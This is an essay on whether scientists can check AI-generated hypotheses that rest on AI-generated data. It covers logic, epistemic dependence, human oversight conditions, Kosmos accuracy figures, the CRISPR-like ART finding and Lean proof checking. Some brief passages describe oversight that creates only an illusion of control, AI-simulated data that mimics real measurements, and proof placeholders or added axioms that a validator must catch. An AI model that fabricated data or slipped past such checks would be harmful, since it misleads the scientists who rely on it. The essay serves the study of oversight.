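# Can Humans Check AI-Generated Hypotheses by Reasoning from AI-Generated Premises?

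## The question and the terms it needs

AI systems now carry out many of the steps that lead to a new scientific claim, including choosing experiments, running the equipment, analysing the results, looking for patterns and proposing hypotheses. People then have to decide which hypotheses to believe. They can read the system's argument and check whether it is coherent, but much of what they reason from, often including the data, comes from the same system. How much they can establish this way is partly a question of logic and partly one of how scientists come to rely on work they have not done themselves.

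In an invented example, an AI system runs a laboratory that studies how well compounds withstand heat. It reports that 40 compounds with a structural feature, F, survived heating. From this it generalizes that compounds with F survive heating, and predicts that compound X, which nobody has heated yet, will survive too. A chemist reads the report, derives the prediction from the general rule, finds no fault and approves it.

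The case is simplified but plausible. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes AI and robots running experiments around the clock, on anything from battery chemistry to cancer therapies. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for yeast biology that follows much the same steps as the invented laboratory. The system searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for general rules, linked the rules to measurements of amino acids inside the cells, and produced 1,933 hypotheses. Language-model agents designed experiments to test a few of them, and robots did most of the bench work. People prepared stock solutions, carried some plates and files between machines, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety.

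One of the rules linked poor resistance to lithium with low levels of the amino acid arginine, so it was reasonable to hypothesize that feeding the yeast cells arginine would restore their resistance. The experiment was inconclusive. For three of the nine hypotheses the team reported on, the yeast's resistance shifted in the predicted direction.

### What the chemist checked

Written out, the case of compound X contains four claims:

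1. Forty compounds with F survived heating.
2. Every compound with F survives heating.
3. X has F.
4. X will survive heating.

A premise is a claim that a piece of reasoning starts from and does not itself establish. The chemist reasons from the rule about F, together with the statement that X has F, to the prediction about X, so the rule and the statement are her premises. Both are AI-generated premises, meaning that she has them only because an AI system measured, labelled, simulated, retrieved or inferred them. The rule is also a generalization, a claim about all or most cases of a kind that someone or something has inferred from some of them. The prediction about X is a hypothesis: a claim put forward for testing and not yet accepted. (The rule is not much better established than the hypothesis. It just comes earlier in the argument.)

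The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a valid argument as one whose form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. A sound argument is valid and also has true premises. The chemist has confirmed that her argument is valid, but it would be equally valid if F were "a name containing the letter e". Lander University's *Introduction to Logic* notes that validity alone cannot assure us that any statement in an argument is true.

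The argument's soundness depends on facts she has not checked. Perhaps the system misread a spectrum and X does not have F. Or perhaps the laboratory heated 60 compounds with F, and 20 of them decomposed. The report that 40 survived would then be true, but the rule would be false, and her derivation would look the same.

The second possibility concerns the weakest step in the argument, the inductive step from 40 compounds to all of them. According to Texas A&M University's logic notes, the premises of an inductive argument are meant to make the conclusion probable without guaranteeing it. The forty-first compound may crumble however carefully the laboratory handled the first forty. How much support the forty give depends on facts outside the argument's form, such as how varied the compounds were and whether the system picked them because they already looked sturdy. Deduction, by contrast,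 cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The chemist did the deductive step herself and took the inductive one from the system. If the rule is only that *most* compounds with F survive, the last step also becomes inductive, since X may be an exception.

Here, a check on a claim is a procedure that would probably have turned out differently if the claim were false. The chemist's review was a check on whether the prediction follows from the premises, because she would probably have noticed if the system had made a serious logical error. But it was not a check on whether X survives the test temperature, because she would have read the same report, followed the same derivation and given the same approval even if X decomposes well below that temperature.

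*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems. It starts from the observation that science advances when evidence can change a conclusion, and it tests AI research agents on versions of a problem that preserve, withdraw or reverse the evidence. The agents scored well on the ordinary version but often kept their original answer when the evidence changed. The chemist's verdict would also stay the same if the furnace results were reversed and the report left as it is, because she never saw them.

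It would change with outside evidence, which is evidence obtained without relying on the AI system whose claims are being checked. The chemist could make some X, confirm its structure on an instrument that the system does not control, and heat it in her own furnace. Asking the system to repeat its run may expose a mixed-up sample, but if the laboratory's thermometer reads 50 degrees too high, it will probably do so again. Heidari and Mohseni (2026) make a related demand in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, arguing that people need a check that "does not rest wholly on the systems being checked" to confirm that an AI system stays accurate in new domains. The word "wholly" allows for mixed cases. If the chemist uses her own furnace but takes the sample from a jar that the system labelled, she has outside evidence about how the sample behaves when heated, but she still relies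 on the system for evidence that the sample is X.

### Where the forty results came from

So far the forty results have counted simply as data. But "AI-generated data" can mean at least three things, and what the chemist has depends a good deal on which one applies.

The system may have measured the compounds with apparatus that it runs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes self-driving laboratories, in which algorithms use the accumulated results to select the next experiments, automated equipment carries them out, and the new results update the model. If the forty results came from such a laboratory, forty samples actually went into a furnace, and a compound that fell apart would normally have produced a different reading. Someone or something still has to interpret the reading, however, and *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues that physical experiments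 do not remove the risk of misinterpretation. It holds that, after a correction in the journal *Nature*, readers should no longer take the results of A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making inorganic materials, as a settled discovery of 43 new materials.

Alternatively, a model may have inferred some of the results from measurements of other things. Suppose the laboratory heated ten compounds and a model estimated the behaviour of the other thirty from their structures. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is the best-known source of such data. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that researchers have not tested most of its predictions but still take them at face value in further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, where experiments come much later. Inferred data can be very good, but in the chemist's case they carry an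 additional risk. If the model has already associated F with heat resistance, it will tend to predict that compounds with F survive, and its thirty estimates will then look like thirty pieces of support for the rule.

Finally, the results may be simulated, without any measurement of the compounds. A simulation built on well-tested physics can tell a chemist a lot, but a language model can also produce numbers that merely look right. *Realistic quantum device data synthesized by consumer AI* (2026) showed that ordinary AI products can imitate data from quantum devices, including the noise of common instruments. The products did not need to learn from the specialised literature, because some of the clearest signals in the field follow fairly simple mathematical models. The paper recommends that researchers share large volumes of primary data, since a long, consistent run of measurements is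 much harder to fake than a few convincing plots. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) compared numbers from language models with data from a real physical experiment, using the laws of physics as the standard, and concluded that the models fail to generate scientific data beyond what their training covered.

All three kinds could sit in one table of forty rows, and the word "survived" would look the same in each row.

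### Relying on work one has not checked

The chemist may not have been careless by the ordinary standards of science. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), a philosophy paper, argued that scientists routinely believe things for which they do not themselves have the evidence. Epistemic dependence means believing something because of reasons that someone or something else has and that one has not examined. In Hardwig's formula, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a proposition, *p*. B's reasons are evidence that A knows the subject and has done the necessary work, but they add nothing to the case for *p* itself.

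Hardwig's main example is a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data. The team then split into five groups, which went through more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 events to isolate 47 that involved short-lived charmed particles. No single person could have done the experiment, and many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Hardwig observes that scientists don't usually repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems suspicious. A researcher who refused to depend on anyone would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who deferred sensibly.

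If that is right, the chemist's dependence on premises she has not checked is not by itself an objection to what she did. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) extends Hardwig's view by treating science as a network in which people, instruments and now AI systems share the work but differ in authority and trustworthiness.

However, Hardwig required that a chain of appeals to authority end with someone who has the evidence. The physics collaboration met this requirement because some group had measured the pictures behind each number. Whether the invented laboratory meets it depends on which kind of data the chemist has received. Furnace readings are evidence, even if no person has looked at them yet. If a language model made up the readings, the chain does not end in evidence. Heidari and Mohseni add that depending on a human expert is acceptable because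 a member of the community understands the matter, and others can question that person and hold them to account. They argue that an AI output no human understands leaves a gap. Philosophers dispute whether a system's proven reliability can fill it.

### When oversight is meaningful

The chemist's approval is also supposed to stop a bad hypothesis from going any further. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) study this kind of oversight in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, use "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, and name four conditions that a person must meet to oversee effectively.

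- **Causal power.** The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work is what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", and so is a "reject" box if the laboratory goes ahead regardless.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to see that something is going wrong and what would help. Complete knowledge is not necessary.
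- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and follow through with it. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person actually wants to reduce the risk. A chemist under orders to approve as many compounds as possible might not.

Each condition comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting. A shorter version of the account works for checking hypotheses. Oversight is meaningful when the person doing it can find out that something is wrong and act on it.

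Even if the chemist has real authority to reject the hypothesis, is well rested and means well, she still lacks adequate epistemic access. With only the system's report, she has little chance of discovering that a reading is wrong or that 20 failures are missing, and greater care would not help much. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that successful error detection depends on whether the errors are detectable, on the overseer's ability and on whether the available interventions work. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

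The chemist does have her training. If she knows from earlier work that F weakens a molecule at high temperature, forty survivors should surprise her. That knowledge is outside evidence because it did not come from the system, but it is uncertain how much it will help her. *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science* (Rathkopf, 2025) describes the characteristic errors of generative models as incorrect yet superficially plausible, and plausible errors are the least likely to surprise her.

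Ratti (2026) develops a similar standard for scientific tools in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*. Scientists have control over a tool to the extent that it meets the accepted standards of their field and some of them can trace how it reached its result. The chemist can trace how the prediction came from the rule, but not how the rule came from the furnace.

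### Two answers

There are two opposed things to say about her approval, and both have defenders.

One view is that reasoning from AI-generated premises is ordinary scientific reliance. Physicists use numbers from colleagues whose work they could not repeat, and the chemist uses a rule from a system whose work she did not repeat. *Of opaque oracles* defends a version of this view, using AlphaFold2 as its example. It argues that scientists may rely on a system whose inner workings they cannot follow, provided trustworthy researchers have shown by empirical tests that it is reliable for the use in question. If someone has done this for the laboratory's heating results and its generalizations, the chemist's derivation is a sensible last step, and requiring her to redo all the earlier work would hold her to a stricter standard than other scientists.

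The other answer is that her reasoning checks nothing that matters. The derivation would have been valid whatever happened in the furnace, so her approval adds no evidence for the hypothesis, and it may even do harm. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors approve the output of an AI tool named DocBot. Their approval does not make the diagnoses more accurate, but it may make patients trust them more. Similarly, a colleague who sees the chemist's name on the report may assume that someone has tested whether X survives heating, and decide not to test it.

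## What AI research systems supply and how often it is right

Whether to rely on an AI system's report depends on how much of the work the system did and how often that kind of work is right. Benchmark scores are plentiful, but developers much less often ask experts which sentences in a system's finished reports are correct. The clearest figures from such checks come from a system called Kosmos, and they vary a good deal with the kind of claim.

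### Four roles, sometimes one system

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), anthropologist Lisa Messeri and psychologist Molly Crockett sorted the uses that scientists imagine for AI into four roles. These roughly follow the stages of a research project. An Oracle reads the literature and proposes hypotheses. A Surrogate produces data that would be hard or expensive to collect, for instance by standing in for human survey participants. A Quant analyses datasets too large or complex for people to handle, and an Arbiter judges the finished study, as peer reviewers do.

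How a person can check an output depends on the AI's role. If an Oracle cites a paper, the person can look it up. Anyone with the data and enough patience can redo a Quant's analysis. A Surrogate's numbers are harder to check because they may be based on nothing but the model that produced them. The value of an Arbiter's verdict depends on how good the Arbiter's judgment is.

Much data gathering doesn't fit any of the four well, since the agent just fetches existing records, but it can still go wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described how agents make mistakes in biological databases: they accidentally mix records from two collections, treat partial genomes as complete, or miss relevant records because the labelling is inconsistent. In a table, a gene missing from a partial genome looks the same as a gene the organism lacks.

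Scientists already give AI work at several of these stages. Anthropic says researchers have used Claude Science, its research workbench, for tasks such as analyzing single-cell RNA sequencing data, designing gene-editing screens and predicting protein structures. According to R&D World, the product connects to more than 60 scientific databases and includes a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations before the user gets the results. One product can therefore act as Oracle, Quant and Arbiter, and as Surrogate when it predicts a structure that nobody has measured.

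If the invented heat laboratory worked this way, a mistaken association between F and heat resistance would affect more than the Surrogate's estimates for unheated compounds. As Oracle, the same model would tend to suggest compounds with F. As Quant, it might dismiss a crumbled sample as an outlier, and as Arbiter it would probably rate the conclusion as plausible. If four people with different training did these jobs, one of them might well object to the association.

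A reviewer agent is still useful for catching a miscopied number or a citation to a paper that does not exist, because those errors don't depend much on anyone's view of the chemistry. Judging whether a result is right is harder. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes ChemCrow, a chemistry agent from 2023 built on the language model GPT-4. Its developers reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when it evaluated its own work. GPT-4 is a weak model by 2026 standards, so this is evidence of a risk but little evidence of how large the risk is now.

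### How Kosmos gets from a dataset to a report

Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific that acts as both Oracle and Quant. A scientist gives it a research objective and a dataset, and it works in cycles for up to 12 hours, running up to ten tasks in parallel in each cycle. One type of agent writes and runs analysis code, and another searches for and reads papers. Kosmos adds summaries of their results to a shared "world model", a structured record of the run's findings, which it uses to choose the next cycle's tasks. At the end it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a code notebook.

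An average Kosmos run involves about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Mitchener and colleagues estimate that the same work would take a scientist about four months, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. They use this estimate to show how much labour Kosmos saves, but someone who wanted to redo a run before vouching for it would also need roughly that long. Most readers will only read the reports and follow up a few citations.

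One of the runs used data from an experiment on mice. Researchers had activated neurons that control body temperature, which cooled the animals and protected their brains from injury. They had then measured hundreds of small molecules in the brain tissue. Kosmos had to work out which chemical changes might explain the protection. Its analysis found that the cooled brains had lower levels of the building blocks of nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, but higher levels of finished nucleotides. Its literature search found papers showing that cells save energy in the cold by recycling nucleotides. From these two findings, Kosmos concluded that the cooled brains had switched to recycling nucleotides.

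The original team had reached the same conclusion from the same data but had not yet published it, and the two analyses agreed almost perfectly on the size of the main changes. Kosmos also ruled out the rival explanation, that the brains were making new nucleotides from scratch. Mitchener and colleagues say this last conclusion cannot be definitive, because the dataset recorded the amount of each molecule and not how fast the cells were making it.

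### The test of 102 statements

To measure accuracy, the team took 102 statements from three reports it considered representative and sorted them by origin into data analysis statements, literature statements, and synthesis statements, which interpret the two together. Expert scientists then judged each statement without seeing the code or the papers Kosmos had cited, so they had to run their own analysis or literature search. They marked a statement "Supported" if they could reproduce it or find backing for it in the literature, and "Refuted" if they got a different result.

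| Origin of the statement | Statements | Supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

(Mitchener and colleagues give the percentages and the total. The other counts are the only whole numbers that fit them.)

The synthesis statements, which include the generalizations, were right least often. "These molecules increased in these mice" describes a dataset, while "Cooling protects the brain by making it recycle nucleotides" covers mice that nobody measured and adds a cause. Readers are also most likely to remember the second sentence and use it as a premise later.

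Nineteen statements is a small sample, so a standard 95% interval around 11 out of 19 is wide, from about 36% to 77%. That interval also doesn't account for all 19 coming from just three reports. I would not be surprised by a rate of 70% in a larger sample.

Some of the drop is expected because errors add up. If a synthesis statement needs one result from the data and one from the literature, and errors in the two are independent, both will be right in about 0.855 × 0.821, or 70%, of cases. Roughly three in ten synthesis statements would then rest on at least one false premise before Kosmos had drawn any inference of its own. This calculation simplifies the real process, since a conclusion can be true even if one of its premises is false, and many statements rest on more than two results.

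The evaluators were able to refute statements partly because they could go back to datasets that Kosmos had not produced. In the mouse study, people had run the experiment and measured the tissue, and anyone with the file could analyse it again and get a different answer. The evaluation therefore checked the analysis but not the measurements, because a mislabelled mouse would have misled Kosmos and the evaluators alike. If Kosmos had also generated the measurements, the evaluators could have found mistakes in its calculations but could not have told whether the numbers described any actual mice.

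### Newer tests

The Kosmos figures are a year old, which is a long time in this field. More recent results look better, but many of them instead measure whether the AI's designs work when someone makes them.

In August 2026 Anthropic published the results of a test in which two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that latch onto a chosen target, as many drugs do. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026) reports that the designs succeeded for 14 of the 15 targets. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins. Adaptyv says that it and Anthropic are releasing the protein sequences and the experimental data.

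This is strong evidence about the designs, because each one amounts to a hypothesis, "this protein will bind that target", and a protein that doesn't bind will fail the test however convincing the model's reasoning was. But the figure of 14 out of 15 counts targets, not individual designs, so it is not comparable with the shares in the Kosmos table. It also doesn't show whether AI systems have become better at the kind of statement that Kosmos got wrong most often. They probably have, given how fast the models have improved in general, but confirming this would take another test like the one on the 102 statements.

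Few such tests exist, partly because they are expensive. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution at almost no cost. Biomedical experiments are slow and expensive, and a result may settle only part of the question. Zitnik notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but that evidence for the whole loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, is still often anecdotal.

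### What developers release

A reviewer who has no experiment to go by needs provenance, the record of where a claim came from, including the data, code and sources behind it. In a survey published in August 2026, Ding and colleagues examined how much of that record is public. They screened 125 candidate works and read 26 closely. Of those 26, 24 described systems that someone could run. Most of these systems do computational research, mainly in machine learning.

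Developers have released the code for 83% of the 24 systems, but only 38% come with the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and a trace is a log of the steps it took. For 38% of the systems, developers report a method for checking that a supposedly new result is new. Two people who classified the same systems agreed less often about novelty checks than about what developers had released, so the novelty figure is less reliable.

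When code comes without seeds or traces, a reviewer can run it again, but if the result differs, she can't tell whether the first result was a mistake, a lucky run, or the best of fifty attempts. The chemist's report creates the same problem by omitting the 20 compounds that decomposed. Kosmos gives readers more evidence by linking each statement to a notebook or a paper, although someone still has to check those sources.

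Nine of the systems run a closed loop, in which the results of one round shape the next. Ding and colleagues found that seven of these loops only rerun code mechanically. The developers of another claim that it does more, but they had no external check. Only one system had external validation within the loop, and it predates language-model agents. The survey notes that an earlier line of systems logged their hypotheses and provenance in machine-readable form. That line led to Adam, a robot scientist that made discoveries in yeast genetics in 2009.

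### The hypotheses that are missing

Accuracy tests cover only the hypotheses a system puts forward, so they miss any it never considered. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a model to extract the puzzle addressed by each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. They then had 26 models propose answers, and asked the preprints' authors to rate five of the proposals for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true, and to say whether they would want to pursue them. Altogether, 6,749 scientists replied.

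Every model proposed null hypotheses less often than people did, and people proposed them infrequently. In this study, a null hypothesis is a claim that there is no effect, no difference or no relationship. The paper's abstract goes further than the measured result and says that no model spontaneously proposes them. Bao and colleagues suggest that the models learned this tendency from the literature, where studies that find nothing often go unpublished.

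For the chemist, the null hypothesis would be that F makes no difference to heat resistance. If she had taken it seriously, she would have asked for results on compounds without F. If those survive just as often, F has nothing to do with it, and she can't learn that from the forty survivors with F alone. A system that rarely proposes the null gives its users less reason to ask for the comparison. Messeri and Crockett warn of a similar "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit their AI tools.

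Nobody tested the hypotheses, so a high rating means only that an expert found the idea plausible. The scientists also tended to rate ideas that resembled their own as more probable and to want to pursue them more.

Bao and colleagues also prompted 2025 AI models to act as the Arbiter. On every quality the scientists had rated, the models' scores correlated with the scientists' at 0.35 or less, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and most of the models' scores fell in the upper middle of the scale. A small model that the team trained on the scientists' ratings did much better. Asked which of two biology ideas an expert had rated higher, it chose correctly 62% to 69% of the time, depending on the quality. Human peer reviewers agreed with each other's preferences about 61% of the time on conference papers. So AI systems can learn, at least to some extent, which hypotheses experts prefer, but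 that is different from knowing which hypotheses are true.

### The search by 950 agents

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) reports that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists", which is a clearer division of work between AI and people than in most discoveries. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Researchers first noticed it as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA.

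*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team asked AI agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21.5 hours over 949 sessions without human input, with one agent doing each task and a second reviewing it. The agents scored 3,564 candidate families and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

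An agent made the discovery during a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, it noticed a repeating pattern, counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the array of repeats, a partner gene and the enzyme, which earlier studies had identified. ART occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria.

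The agents searched existing data. MIT Technology Review's *When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?* (2026) compares the search to leafing through a library of DNA sequences that scientists have built up over the years. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that human scientists carried out all the experiments. These scientists, who worked for Anthropic, found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Published data from a virus that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria supported this finding, with these RNAs making up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection.

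The evidence for ART is therefore uneven. Anyone with the sequences can look for the repeats. Laboratory tests and published data support the claim that cells make RNA from them, although confirmation by a laboratory with no stake in Claude's success would strengthen it. That the three parts work together as one system is still a hypothesis. Constantin notes that Anthropic's team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs, and nobody knows what the system is for. Some biologists objected to the word "discovery" for this reason. In a widely shared post quoted by MIT Technology Review, one of them wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part.

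Whether the pattern was new is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished doctoral work describes essentially the same finding. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot prove that it did. *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America news summary, reports that Anthropic denies its team learned from his conversations. The agent's literature search could not have settled the dispute because it would not have found an unpublished thesis.

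The dispute is mostly about credit, but it also affects the evidence. If Rodríguez Mestre found the pattern on his own and nothing from his work reached the agents, two separate searches led to the same system, which is some reason to think the pattern is real. If his work did reach them, the agents' report adds much less to his finding.

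## What valid reasoning can and cannot show about its premises

Errors add up in any argument with several premises, as they probably did in Kosmos's synthesis statements. Even in a valid argument, doubt about the premises carries over to the conclusion, but only up to an exact limit.

### How doubt adds up

The philosopher Ernest Adams measured the uncertainty of a claim as one minus its probability, so a premise with a probability of 0.95 has an uncertainty of 0.05. Adams and Levine state in a 1975 paper that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises.

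A valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false. The chance that at least one premise is false is no larger than the sum of each premise's chance of being false, because the sum counts cases with several false premises more than once.

If five premises each have a probability of 0.95, their uncertainties of 0.05 add up to 0.25, so a conclusion that follows from them has a probability of at least 0.75. With twenty such premises, the uncertainties add up to 1, and the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.

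| Premises, each at 0.95 | Lowest possible probability of the conclusion | Chance that all the premises are true, if they are independent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.36 |

The worst case can happen. In a lottery with twenty tickets and one winner, the claim that a given ticket will lose has a probability of 0.95. The claims about tickets 1 to 5 imply that none of those five will win, which has a probability of exactly 0.75. The twenty claims together imply that no ticket will win, which is certainly false. Adams and Levine also proved a partial converse, that if an argument needs all of its premises, logic alone does not rule out a case as bad as this.

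In most arguments, unlike in the lottery, the premises could all be true. If each premise has a 0.95 chance of being true and the premises are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, the chance that all of them are true is 0.77 for five premises and 0.36 for twenty.

A conclusion can be true even if one of its premises is false, so its probability can be higher than 0.36, the probability that all its premises are true. Compound X, for example, might survive heating because of some feature nobody has noticed, even if the rule about F is false. Suppose a conclusion with twenty premises is still true half the time when at least one of them is false. Its probability is then 0.36 plus half of the remaining 0.64, or 0.68.

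The premises' probabilities therefore determine only a range for the conclusion's probability, from 0.75 to 1 with five premises and from 0 to 1 with twenty. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study how such ranges widen in standard argument forms with three or more premises.

Adams and Levine point out that someone who reasons from two, three or four premises, as in most textbook examples, is unlikely to reach a highly improbable conclusion. If the chemist gives her two premises, the rule about F and the claim that X has F, probabilities of 0.80 and 0.95, then the probability that X survives is at least 0.75. But the 0.80 does not come from the argument. If the rule is only as reliable as Kosmos's synthesis statements, 58% of which experts supported, that minimum falls to 0.53.

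The forty results behind the rule add more doubt. "All forty compounds survived" is a conclusion with forty premises. If each result has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.60. If each has a probability of 0.95, the guaranteed minimum is zero, and if errors are independent, the chance that all forty results are correct is 13%. If even one compound actually crumbled, a rule about every compound is false. Adams's bound covers only valid steps, so it doesn't limit the doubt added when the system generalizes from forty compounds to all of them.

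### What a careful reader can catch

A reader who has only the system's report can still find some errors by reasoning, such as a step that does not follow. Suppose the report's argument were that every compound with F survives heating, compound W survived heating, and therefore W has F. The conclusion does not follow, because compounds without F may survive too. The chemist can see this without knowing anything about W.

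The chemist can also notice premises that contradict each other. If one table includes compound 17 among the survivors at 300 degrees, and a later page lists its decomposition temperature as 240 degrees, at least one entry is wrong. By Adams's bound, the uncertainties of premises that cannot all be true add up to at least 1, so two contradictory entries cannot both have a probability above 0.5. She can learn this without running an experiment, but she does not learn which entry to correct.

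Looking for gaps and contradictions is worthwhile in a long report, but it cannot expose a report that is false and consistent. Replacing "survive" with "crumble" throughout the heat report gives this argument: forty compounds with F crumbled, every compound with F crumbles, X has F, so X will crumble. The new report is exactly as valid and consistent as the old one. At least one of them must be false, yet a reader who examines only the logic will find no fault in either.

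To tell them apart, the chemist needs knowledge from outside the system. The rule about F has consequences for compounds that the system never tested. If every compound with F survives 300 degrees, then so does compound Y, which has F. But she used Y for years in an earlier job and remembers that it chars at 200. Her one-line derivation shows that the rule is false only because she learned this fact about Y independently of the system.

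Deduction helps her most by letting her derive from the rule a claim she can judge, since she can't inspect the furnace readings. Her chances of catching an error depend on how much chemistry she knows. A newcomer could derive the same claim about Y but would have nothing to compare it with. Even an expert may have little to compare it with when a hypothesis concerns a class of compounds that nobody has studied.

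Her outside knowledge does not have to be certain. Suppose that, from her own experience with similar molecules, she is 90% sure X will crumble. The conclusion that X survives then has an uncertainty of 0.9, so the uncertainties of her two premises must add up to at least 0.9. She cannot consistently keep assigning a probability of 0.80 to the rule and 0.95 to the structure. She has to lower at least one of them, but she cannot determine which from the bound alone.

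### When a prediction fails

Suppose the chemist makes some X and heats it, and it crumbles, contrary to the prediction. Since the prediction followed validly from the premises, at least one premise is false. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics never tests one hypothesis alone, because the prediction also relies on other theories and on assumptions about the instruments. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis, one of the other theories or one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which.

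Two similar failed predictions in astronomy had different causes. In the nineteenth century, Uranus departed from the path astronomers had calculated using Newton's laws. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and dropped the assumption that no unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Mercury also departed from its calculated path, and Le Verrier again proposed an unknown planet, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever confirmed one. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity, which showed that the error was in Newton's law.

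In the laboratory, the fault could lie in the rule about F, the claim that X has F, the purity of the sample or the temperature of the furnace. The chemist can reasonably suspect the premise she trusts least, but her trust may come from the system. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the sample and the furnace are fine, the two remaining premises are independent, and X is equally likely to crumble whichever of them is false.

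If she was initially 80% confident in the rule and 95% confident that X has F, then after the failure there is an 83% chance that the rule is false and a 21% chance that X lacks F. (The two add up to more than 100% because both premises may be false.) But if the system had given the rule a 99% probability and she had believed it, then after the same sample crumbled there would be only a 17% chance that the rule is false and an 84% chance that X lacks F.

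Checking the premises is even harder when the system also proposes which one to drop. After a compound crumbles, the system might reply that the sample was probably impure. This is reasonable, since impure samples do ruin experiments, but it is another AI-generated premise, and accepting it allows the rule to be kept. If the next compound crumbles too, the system can attribute the failure to the furnace. A model that already associates F with heat resistance can produce these explanations without any intent to mislead.

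The chemist can test the proposed explanation as another hypothesis. If impurity was the problem, a purer sample should survive, and an instrument outside the system's control should find the contaminant. She should give little weight to an explanation that makes no new predictions she can check.

### What a proof checker settles

Valid reasoning is most likely to be enough in mathematics, where the premises are a short list of axioms and software can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians most often use the program Lean for this.

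Writing such proofs used to be slow. Hales estimates that formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 person-years. AI systems can now translate written proofs into Lean, and in September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, generated in 11 days.

A proof that long could not be relied on without a computer to check it. If every line had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, the uncertainties would add up to 13, far beyond the point where Adams's bound guarantees anything. If the errors were independent, the chance of a flawless proof would be about two in a million. But Lean's core program, the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if one fails, so a reader does not have to trust the individual lines. She still has to trust the kernel and know which axioms the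 proof uses and what its theorem means.

The kernel is not perfect. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a "soundness bug", a flaw that could let the kernel accept a false theorem. The post still describes Lean code as an important signal once people have run some tests on it.

Software can do part of that testing. A Lean file can compile even though it contains "sorry", a placeholder for a missing proof, or relies on an extra axiom that assumes what the author wanted to prove. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that keeps a language model working on a Lean proof until a separate validator accepts the proof. The validator compares the finished proof with a protected copy of the original statement and rejects placeholders and added axioms, but it can't check whether the original statement was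 the right one.

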